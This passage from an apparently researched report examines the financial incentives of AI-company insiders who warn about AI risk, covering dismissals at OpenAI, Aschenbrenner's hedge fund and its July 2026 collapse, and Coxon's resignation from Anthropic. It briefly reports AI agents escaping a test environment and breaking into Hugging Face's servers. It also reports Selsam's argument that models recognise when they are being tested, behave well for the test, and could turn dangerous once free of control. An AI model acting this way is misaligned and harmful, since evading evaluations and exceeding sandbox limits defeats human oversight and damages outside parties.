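The statement also doesn't show what most insiders think. The signatories from Anthropic and OpenAI made up very roughly a tenth of each company's staff. The others may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never got around to it.

Two of the signatories used much stronger language after they left. Jacob Coxon signed while at Anthropic and resigned in September with a warning about the industry's recklessness. Bilal Chughtai signed while at Google DeepMind. *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) reported that he announced his departure the following week, writing that AI "has the potential to kill us all". They may have felt freer to speak once they had left. But a statement that a thousand people will sign is bound to be milder than one person's own words,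 and more alarmed people are also more likely to quit.

Daniel Selsam is a better test because he gave a strong individual warning while still working as a researcher at OpenAI. He published *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026) on 14 September, after almost five years at the company. If he had kept his equity, he probably had millions of dollars at stake, which would put him in the group that the selection argument predicts will stay silent.

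Selsam argued that slowing down would not be enough. Training already gives models unintended goals, and they often do extreme things to achieve them. A model able to overpower humanity would have many new and harmful ways to pursue such goals, so people should not be confident that it would keep behaving well. He expected safety tests to give little warning, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave accordingly, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous once it was free of human control. He guessed that such a system would cause "runaway industrialization that makes the planet inhospitable to humans".

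This was awkward for a company that relies on safety tests to decide what to release. But Selsam had less to fear than he would have had in 2024, because senior people had just said similar things. Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned of the risks and said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Altman and Amodei both called for slower development that weekend (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). A senior Anthropic employee had also publicly agreed with Coxon's warning (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

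Selsam's argument also relied mostly on general reasoning and incidents that were already public. His case and the others show that by September 2026 current employees could say AI might destroy humanity. These cases are weaker evidence that employees could accuse their own employer or share what they knew with outsiders.

### The October 2026 firings

Soon afterwards, OpenAI had a dispute over that kind of sharing. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

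Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that July, in which a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests for dangerous AI behaviour, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact. Wang had helped run OpenAI's programme for making formal arguments that its systems were safe, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

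OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR that each had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (Huo Jingnan, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

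The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told on his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been given access for recruiting work and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. By their account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking a story to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

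Neither side disputes that Korbak talked to METR at length or that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether these actions broke the rules and whether they were the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot check its claim. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. They say that "internal policies were being developed in real time," which makes it easier to believe that somebody broke a rule but also makes sudden dismissal look harsh.

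OpenAI probably did not fire them simply for worrying about AI. By then, 394 of its employees had signed the July statement, and its chief scientist had voiced similar fears. If safety disagreements played a part, the researchers' close contact with outsiders seems a more likely cause than their opinions. The loss of trust that Achiam predicted in 2024 could also explain the firings, even if nobody leaked anything.

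OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in January 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice this.

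Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared the same effect on their former colleagues, who could no longer tell which contacts with outside groups were allowed. This uncertainty can frighten staff into silence even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because people who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might be forbidden. Researchers who work with outside evaluators have the most reason for caution, and they are among the best informed. If they say less, the public could keep hearing many general warnings from inside AI companies while learning less about the evidence for them.

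The right to warn letter's third principle would have protected the researchers if they had contacted an organisation such as METR without revealing trade secrets. SB 53 probably would not, because it protects only reports to government authorities and to people inside the company.

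## Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024, more than two years before it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It accused him of sharing too much with outsiders. That June he published an essay series forecasting superintelligence by the end of the decade and announced an investment fund that would bet on the forecast. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars in two years, then lost two-thirds of its value in July 2026.

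Aschenbrenner is the main example of a former employee earning money from the knowledge, reputation or contacts gained at an AI company. Reputation and contacts make a forecast easier to sell, but only inside knowledge could make it more accurate.

### Why OpenAI fired him

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, until Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people.

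He gave his side of the dismissal in a four-hour podcast interview, Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, is a friend who once lived for about six months on a Future Fund grant. According to Aschenbrenner, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. After a major security incident at the company a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. He said the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

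In spring 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI and his loyalty to OpenAI. The company searched his files and messages, then fired him for leaking. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he and others asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because the superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year timetable. He also said staff routinely shared such documents with outsiders.

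OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who received the document and had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. But he told Patel that the company had explicitly named the security memo as the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*).

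The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. If the warning over the memo was already on his record, a second offence could have led to dismissal even though the memo was not the official reason. But outsiders can check much less here than in Kokotajlo's case, where leaked company papers confirmed the central claim. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* is very sympathetic to Aschenbrenner but notes that it has only his side of the story.

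### The equity he turned down

Like Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. He told Patel that the company had offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed, and that he had declined because "freedom is priceless".

Unlike Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner had no vested equity, because OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his vesting cliff. Its offer was therefore closer to an ordinary severance deal. He drew this distinction himself, telling Patel that it was "pretty rough" to attach such conditions to vested equity but that a severance agreement might be different. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* suspects that OpenAI fired him before the cliff to gain this leverage over him. The date alone is weak evidence of that, since anyone who leaves within the first year misses a twelve-month cliff.

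Because Aschenbrenner's units had not vested, OpenAI's promise of May 2024 did not cover them. Unless the company made him another offer later, he went without the money, whereas Kokotajlo probably kept his.

A million dollars was a lot to a 22-year-old who, as Patel put it, had no savings built up. But refusing may also have helped him financially. In his essay he accuses America's leading AI companies of treating security as "an afterthought", which he could hardly have done after promising never to criticise OpenAI. The essay then helped to attract investors. Goldman writes that the fund appeared so quickly that some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI. If they were right, making that promise would have endangered an opportunity worth far more than the equity, but if he thought of the fund only afterwards, he gave up the million with much less to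 gain.

### What the essay predicted

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated from two trends. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had contributed roughly another threefold gain a year. Multiplied together, they give about a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", which includes turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer and carry out long projects.

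Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 would produce AI that could do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make ten years of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and he expected superintelligence to follow by the end of the decade.

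The essay is a warning as well as a forecast, but loss of control is not the main danger it describes. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "not a doomer" and that superintelligence with the wrong goals was probably not the biggest risk from AI. He still thought it could be catastrophic, and wrote that at the extreme, failure could look like "a robot rebellion". Companies teach models to behave largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't understand the answers. A human rater could not tell, for example, whether a million lines of code in a language the AI had invented contained a hidden security flaw. He believed that researchers could solve the problem, but he was frightened that AI might go from human level to far beyond it in under a year, leaving little time to notice and fix mistakes.

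He was more concerned about China. He argued that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect giving them to the Chinese government, and that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whoever had it first. He wanted much tighter security and a huge American effort to build data centres and power plants, and he expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Several of the companies his fund later invested in would benefit from that construction.

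Aschenbrenner says in the introduction to his essay that he used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", or talk around San Francisco. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that he had taken what was "already common wisdom" inside the leading companies and packaged it unusually well. By both accounts, he was selling readers and investors opinions that insiders shared and few people on Wall Street had heard, rather than any company's secrets.

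### From forecast to portfolio

Aschenbrenner announced the fund alongside the essay it is named after. Patel opened the interview by introducing him as the founder of a new investment firm and mentioned that the essay was coming out the same day.

One chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, explains the investment idea. A cluster is a large group of linked chips, which companies use to train a model. Aschenbrenner projected both the largest cluster and the world's total spending on AI:

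| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Power it needs | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

The 2030 cluster alone would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States produced in 2024, and American output had grown by barely 5% in a decade. He therefore thought power was probably the tightest limit on AI's growth. Specialised memory and the packaging that connects it to processors were already scarce too. If demand grew as he expected, companies that supplied power, memory or packaging could sell more at higher prices.

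He told Patel that the order of the bets mattered as much as the forecast. He said the chip designer Nvidia had been the only good investment until then, because it was the only large company that got most of its growth from AI. He expected the gains to spread to chip factories, memory and power, and later to companies like Google. Eventually, he expected fast growth to push up interest rates, and the fund would bet against bonds. He thought an investor could "maybe make 100x" if the market came to believe in AGI. He also knew the danger of being right too early, and called avoiding ruinous losses "task number one and two".

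The first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they and others put in roughly $225 million. According to Goldman, Aschenbrenner met Patrick Collison at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. These contacts did not come through his year at OpenAI, which seems to have mattered more to investors who did not know him. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put in his own money and became an adviser, told Goldman that he was struck by Aschenbrenner's insider perspective.

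Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman as director of research. Shulman, an AI forecaster, had once worked at Clarium Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund. In the interview, Aschenbrenner had cited Thiel's fund as a cautionary example, saying that it "blew up" and that critics would say his own idea was similarly "too theoretical".

The fund's holdings followed the essay closely. By the end of 2025 it reported about $5.5 billion of exposure to American shares, according to *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026). The biggest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centres. Others included CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and several Bitcoin miners. In the essay, Aschenbrenner had wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their electricity contracts. Bitcoin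 miners also control large supplies of electricity, and many were converting their sites to AI. The fund also invested in memory companies such as SK Hynix and Sandisk.

It also sold shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen or a loss if it has risen. The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion* lists the software companies Salesforce and Intuit among these bets, on the theory that AI models would soon destroy much of their business. In May 2026 Stockopedia's *Picks and Shovels US* described Aschenbrenner as betting against the biggest AI stocks, including chipmakers, but The Free Press lists chipmakers among the shares he had bought. They may both be right, since he could have favoured memory makers while betting against other chip companies, and his positions changed over time.

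Public filings show only part of the fund's portfolio. American funds must report their US-listed shares and some options, but not their short sales or their stakes in private companies. In March 2026 Goldman wrote that the fund was betting more on electricity and computing capacity than on the companies that build AI models, which was a reasonable reading of the filings. By that July the fund also had several billion dollars invested in Anthropic.

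### Leverage and margin calls

The fund did very well at first, gaining 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managing over $1.5 billion by October. AI shares fell sharply in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, and they bought while others sold. Duncan told Goldman that a large technology fund kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

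Much of the later gain depended on leverage, or investing with borrowed money. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Lenders protect themselves by requiring the borrower's own money to stay above a set share of the portfolio. If it drops below that level, they make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a fund without spare cash has to sell investments.

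Suppose a fund has $100 of investors' money, borrows $300, and must keep its equity to at least a quarter of its holdings. Prices then fall 10% twice.

| | Holdings | Debt | Investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Prices fall 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 |
| The fund sells $120 of shares and repays debt | $240 | $180 | $60 |
| Prices fall another 10% | $216 | $180 | $36 |

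The shares have fallen by 19%, and the investors have lost 64% of their money. Even if every share returned to its original price, they would not recover all of it, because the fund sold a third of its portfolio at a low price. The remaining holdings would be worth about $267, and the investors would have about $87.

The Free Press described this way of investing as "full Kelly", after the Kelly criterion, a formula for the size of bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For shares, the formula divides the expected return above the cost of borrowing by the variance of returns, a measure of how widely they swing. If a portfolio's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 50%, the variance is 0.25, and the formula supports holding shares worth four times the investor's own money only if the investor expects them to return 100% a year more than the loan costs. Aschenbrenner might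 have expected close to that if he thought his forecast was right and share prices did not yet reflect it. If he expected less, he was betting more than even the Kelly formula recommends, which slows long-run growth and raises the risk of ruin.

### The sale to Citadel

In late July 2026 investors grew anxious about how much companies were spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns. Roytburg reports that shares such as SK Hynix and Sandisk fell 30% and that chip stocks had their worst month since 2002. The shares that had risen most fell hardest, while the wider market stayed near its record. Morgan Stanley's index of this kind of trade lost 17.4% in four trading days, its worst four-day fall ever, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026).

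The short bets, which should have reduced the fund's losses, added to them because shares of software companies such as Adobe rose as AI infrastructure stocks fell. Banks made margin calls, and the fund sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices lower. According to the Journal, rival traders had worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it, expecting him to have to sell. In a letter to investors, he compared the week to a bank run.

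On Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner was looking for buyers for his private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic stake, but that deal fell through. The Collisons spent hours at his office while he negotiated past midnight with the hedge funds Citadel and Millennium. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of his public portfolio at more than 10% below market prices. The discount was especially expensive because the fund was leveraged. For example, if the shares sold were worth three times the investors' remaining money, a 10% discount would cost the investors 30% of that money.

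Aschenbrenner used the proceeds to repay his lenders and kept the Anthropic stake. He told investors that the fund was down 67% for the month but still up 80% for the year, and that he took "full responsibility". The fund had about $10 billion left.

Estimates of the fund's peak size range from more than $20 billion to about $45 billion. The lower figure comes from Stanciuc and from the Financial Times, as relayed in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The higher one comes from Roytburg and from BigGo Finance, citing CNBC. The fund's returns suggest a figure in between. If it had $10 billion left after losing 67% in July, it began the month with about $30 billion, assuming that investors added or withdrew little during the month. A fund that began with $45 billion would have had nearly $15 billion left. The higher figure may include borrowed money or date from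 a brief high before the end of June, and the lower one may be an earlier or more cautious count. The $35 billion in the Free Press headline appears to be $45 billion minus $10 billion. If the fund began July with $30 billion, investors lost about $20 billion that month.

### What investors made, and what he made

Investors' returns from the fund in 2026 depend heavily on when they invested. The fund told investors in November that it had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. Those figures imply a gain of 439% in the first half, which matches a return that Stanciuc reports without giving the period.

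| | $100 invested on 1 January 2026 | $100 invested on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | $539 | |
| End of July | About $180 | $33 |
| End of September | About $189 | $35 |

The January investor had nearly twice their original money, down from more than five times in June. The July investor needed a gain of 186% to break even.

Many investors probably joined too late to get the full return counted from January. The fund managed a little over $1.5 billion in October 2025 and perhaps $30 billion at the end of June 2026, about twenty times as much. Its return in the first half of 2026 multiplied its money by 5.4, so the rest of the growth must have come from new money or from gains in the last months of 2025. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the trading firm, which had invested in the fund, said the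 July losses left its stake flat for the year. The fund was still up 80% at that point, so Jane Street may have added money during the spring. Its investment was still up over its whole life.

Aschenbrenner's own result is harder to work out. A spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that he had "almost all of his net worth" in the fund. If he kept it there, he lost the same percentage as his investors in July. Stanciuc writes that the collapse erased a fortune on paper, but any money Aschenbrenner had kept in the fund since January would still have grown by 88.5%.

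He also earns fees, but the fund does not appear to have published their terms. Hedge funds have traditionally charged about 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. If Situational Awareness charges that 20%, the manager's share of the profit on each $100 invested in January would have been about $110 at the end of June and $22 at the end of September. Managers usually collect this share at the end of the year, so the June figure would have existed only on paper. The manager would collect no share of profits on $100 invested in July, but would not have to pay back any of the $65 loss. Under such terms, fees give a manager more to gain than to lose from a large bet, although having his own savings in the fund gives him a reason to be more careful.

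Aschenbrenner also wanted influence. He told Patel that most people who understood AI worked inside AI companies and couldn't speak freely. He said the fund would make him independent enough to speak publicly and advise important people. By 2025 he was meeting privately with technology executives and policymakers. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who fear an AI catastrophe "basically think he sold out", a charge discussed in a later section.

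### Subpoenas, a November letter and a possible relaunch

In August the SEC subpoenaed large banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, point out that such an inquiry may end without any action and does not mean the fund is the target of an investigation. The fund said it expected regulators to look closely at funds with dramatic losses and would cooperate fully.

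By then the fund was investing again. It made a $400 million bet in early August, barely a week after the sale to Citadel. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that on 30 September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that provides computing for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November. If the fund kept all of them, its stake shrank to about $165 million, and the loss was less than 3% of the whole fund. The filing shows only that date's holdings, so the fund may have sold before the shares fell.

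In a letter to investors that November, Aschenbrenner wrote that many of the fund's predictions had come true, "and yet we also learned how wrong we could be". He promised a new attitude to risk: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." By existential risk he meant the ruin of the fund.

Aschenbrenner's forecast had not become more cautious. In his letter to investors, he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, and predicts that Nvidia will lose its lasting advantage over competitors. He also projects that the leading AI companies' combined revenue will exceed an annual rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

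Aschenbrenner has also talked to investors and banks about rebuilding the fund, according to Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times. He may raise new money in 2027 and start borrowing again, although he told investors in July that the leverage was gone. Neither plan is final. JPMorgan withdrew its lending after the crisis, and he has approached Jefferies, a bank that had earlier turned the fund down over concerns about how it protected itself against losses. The firm now has about 30 employees, up from the eight it disclosed in June, and wants to hire a chief risk officer.

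### Ties to Anthropic

Aschenbrenner never worked at Anthropic, but he has more reported ties to it than to any other AI developer:

- The fund owned an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing in November 2026. His November letter calls Anthropic the investment he would make the largest "by some margin" even if he were starting again.
- Fortune reported on 31 July 2026 that he was marrying Avital Balwit that weekend. She is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had worked with Aschenbrenner at the FTX Future Fund.
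- Sholto Douglas, a senior researcher at Anthropic, is a friend and former roommate. He discussed the essay with Aschenbrenner and defended the fund to Goldman, saying that Aschenbrenner was putting his "money where my mouth is". The essay thanks both Douglas and Balwit for "formative discussions".
- He has hosted social evenings for researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Anthropic shares are the clearest conflict of interest. If the stake was worth $5 billion in a fund of a little over $10 billion, a 10% rise in Anthropic's value would add nearly 5% to the fund. Aschenbrenner gains if investors come to share his view of how fast AI will improve, and he could lose heavily if fear of AI led governments to restrict Anthropic. The fund may sell some of the shares, so the size of the conflict could change quickly.

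The personal ties are harder to weigh because they could make Aschenbrenner better informed about Anthropic, less willing to criticise it, or both. They are not evidence that anyone passed him confidential information. He also held his main views on AI before the fund owned any of Anthropic.

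## Warners who gave up one stake and kept or gained another

Aschenbrenner is hard to classify simply as a warner who profited, because he turned down nearly $1 million from OpenAI before he built a fund worth billions. Others are even harder to classify. Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic equity by resigning, but he still owns part of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety and built a company worth about a trillion dollars. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI and went to work for a competitor. To judge whether money may have influenced their warnings, a listener needs to know both what they had given up and what they still owned when they spoke.

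### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. CTV News reported that in 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He left after four months, announcing on X on 8 September that he was quitting the industry. He wrote of the two companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

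By the following evening the post had more than 115 million views. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that read it, but it still reached far more people than most insiders' warnings. Coxon had helped it spread by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive beforehand. Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction, because Coxon had revealed no secrets and others had said similar things for years. He attributed the reaction to timing, since AI systems had recently broken out of several companies' test environments.

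*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete. He did not accuse either company of faking it. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

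The next day Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". As an example, he mentioned skipping steps in the oversight of AI systems.

This admission weakens his case against Anthropic, because his charge of irresponsibility is based on the race and not on any misconduct he witnessed there. But it also makes him more believable, because he could easily have hinted at something worse to damage the company or make his exit look more heroic, and outsiders would have struggled to disprove it.

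### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He answered Coxon on X, writing "Jacob is correct here" and adding that people at the company really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track to" solve it.

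Stanciuc paraphrases this as Anthropic not being on a path to finding a plan, which is slightly stronger than what Hubinger wrote. Coxon had posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away. The estimate in Hubinger's reply covers ten years, and he does not say how much of the risk falls in the first four.

Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction but did not agree that the company was acting irresponsibly. Both men thought the danger was serious and had no solution, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep working there.

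Hubinger presumably had Anthropic equity when he wrote this, ten weeks before the company's stock market listing. Telling future shareholders that the company had no plan for its most serious problem was unlikely to raise the share price. He was probably not risking his job, though, since Anthropic's chief executive had already signed the July statement about AI escaping human control.

### What Coxon gave up at Anthropic

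Coxon left before his vesting cliff, so he gave up the chance to earn equity, though the headline on Mills's interview says that he "gave up his equity". Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked equity he had already earned.

The size of Coxon's grant is unknown. If it was worth $6 million over four years, he had worked for $500,000 of it when he left, but none had vested. If he had stayed two more months, he would have passed the cliff in early November and received $750,000 in vested shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so he could soon have started selling them.

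Coxon must have known that a listing was likely. Four days before he resigned, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described organisations that were already waiting for the AI companies to go public. He could have stayed quiet until November, collected his shares and then published the same warning. He did not wait, which suggests that he thought the matter was urgent or did not want the money on those terms. Most people who resign lose unvested equity that would take years more work to earn, so their resignations are much weaker evidence that they thought the matter was urgent.

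Leaving early also let him tell Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, which he could not have said truthfully with vested shares. He gained a public reputation too. He told Wired that he might next write independent commentary similar to *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, or work for an auditor or regulator if the worst did not happen. Gizmodo wrote that he would almost certainly have more choices than before. But he could not have counted on 115 million views, and wanting attention is hardly suspicious in someone trying to warn the public.

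### His OpenAI equity

Coxon still had equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, when he resigned from Anthropic. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept vested stock. But Coxon's OpenAI equity puts him in much the same position.

The amount is unknown, but another former employee's equity gives a rough sense of scale. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho worked at OpenAI for eight months and has about $700,000 of equity that he cannot sell. Coxon worked there for at least two years, three times as long. On similar terms he would have earned about $2.1 million, although his terms may have differed and he may have sold some shares. The stake he kept could therefore be larger than the one he gave up.

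OpenAI's buyback in August 2026 was open to former staff. Coxon still had some shares a few weeks later. He may have chosen to keep them, or a limit on sales or an eligibility rule may have stopped him from selling.

His statement about Anthropic's valuation is true but leaves out OpenAI's. If talk of extinction works as advertising, it could also raise the price of OpenAI's shares. A warning that hurt Anthropic specifically could send customers to OpenAI, and most headlines described Coxon as an Anthropic researcher. He also told Mills that "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI" at times helped people justify pushing ahead. A suspicious reader could take that remark as a shareholder defending his investment.

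That reading fits poorly with the rest of what he said. He accused both companies of irresponsibility in the same sentence, whereas someone protecting OpenAI shares would have criticised only Anthropic. He also wanted AI development to slow down, which would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders much more than they could gain from a rival's embarrassment.

Suppose his stake was worth $2 million. If his warning raised OpenAI's value by 1% at Anthropic's expense, he would gain $20,000. If it led to strict rules for both companies that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, he would lose $400,000. Raising the chance of such rules by five percentage points would create an expected loss large enough to cancel the gain. One person's post probably affects either outcome much less than this, but the possible loss is still 20 times the possible gain. On these numbers, the OpenAI stake gave him a reason to say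 less than he did.

The calculation would change if talk of danger raised share prices across the industry by more than a few percent. Nobody has measured that effect well, so the direction of Coxon's bias is uncertain. At least some people speak against their own holdings. Ho, for example, says AI companies are hugely overvalued, even though he cannot yet sell his shares and would lose money if buyers came to agree with him.

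### The question at Stanford

On 9 November 2026, Coxon spoke publicly at Stanford University with Rob Reich, associate director of its institute for human-centred AI. Reich, who has advised California on how to carry out its transparency law for advanced AI, asked Coxon whether giving away his OpenAI equity would improve his moral credibility.

The phrase "moral credibility" covers both whether Coxon means what he says and whether he is entitled to say it. Someone could be certain he is sincere and still object to his owning part of a company he accuses of gambling with people's lives, because he will be richer if the gamble succeeds. Giving the equity away would answer that objection and remove the suspicion that he is trying to affect OpenAI's share price.

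It would be much less useful as evidence about his September warning, because he owned the equity when he gave the warning. A gift made after a public question is also weaker evidence of conviction than one nobody asked for, since refusing would by then damage his reputation. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the money, because he earned it as pay for past work and giving it up would not undo that work. Savings could let him speak without depending on a new employer or donors, much as Aschenbrenner hoped his own fund would let him do.

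Giving away shares in a private company is also complicated. OpenAI staff had complained for years that they could not donate their equity. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could take part in a donation round. It is unknown whether Coxon's shares qualify.

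Even donating the shares might not end the conflict of interest at once. If Coxon gave $2 million of shares to a charity he cared about and the price doubled before the charity could sell, it would receive $4 million. He would no longer gain personally, but he would still have a reason to want a high price. He could avoid this by selling the shares and donating the cash, if OpenAI let him take part in a tender offer. He could also publish how much equity he has and how much he has sold, which would let listeners judge the size of the conflict and require him to give up only some privacy.

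### Anthropic, a protest that became a company

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

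According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Altman's biographer Keach Hagey similarly found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also power struggles and personal slights, especially between Amodei and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader. These accounts do not contradict each other, because people can leave a company both over a principle and because they cannot stand a colleague.

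The founders' later wealth is poor evidence of why they left. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Dario Amodei told Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. He has an interest in remembering it that way, but the claim is plausible because in 2021 ChatGPT did not yet exist and few people expected chatbots to become a huge business.

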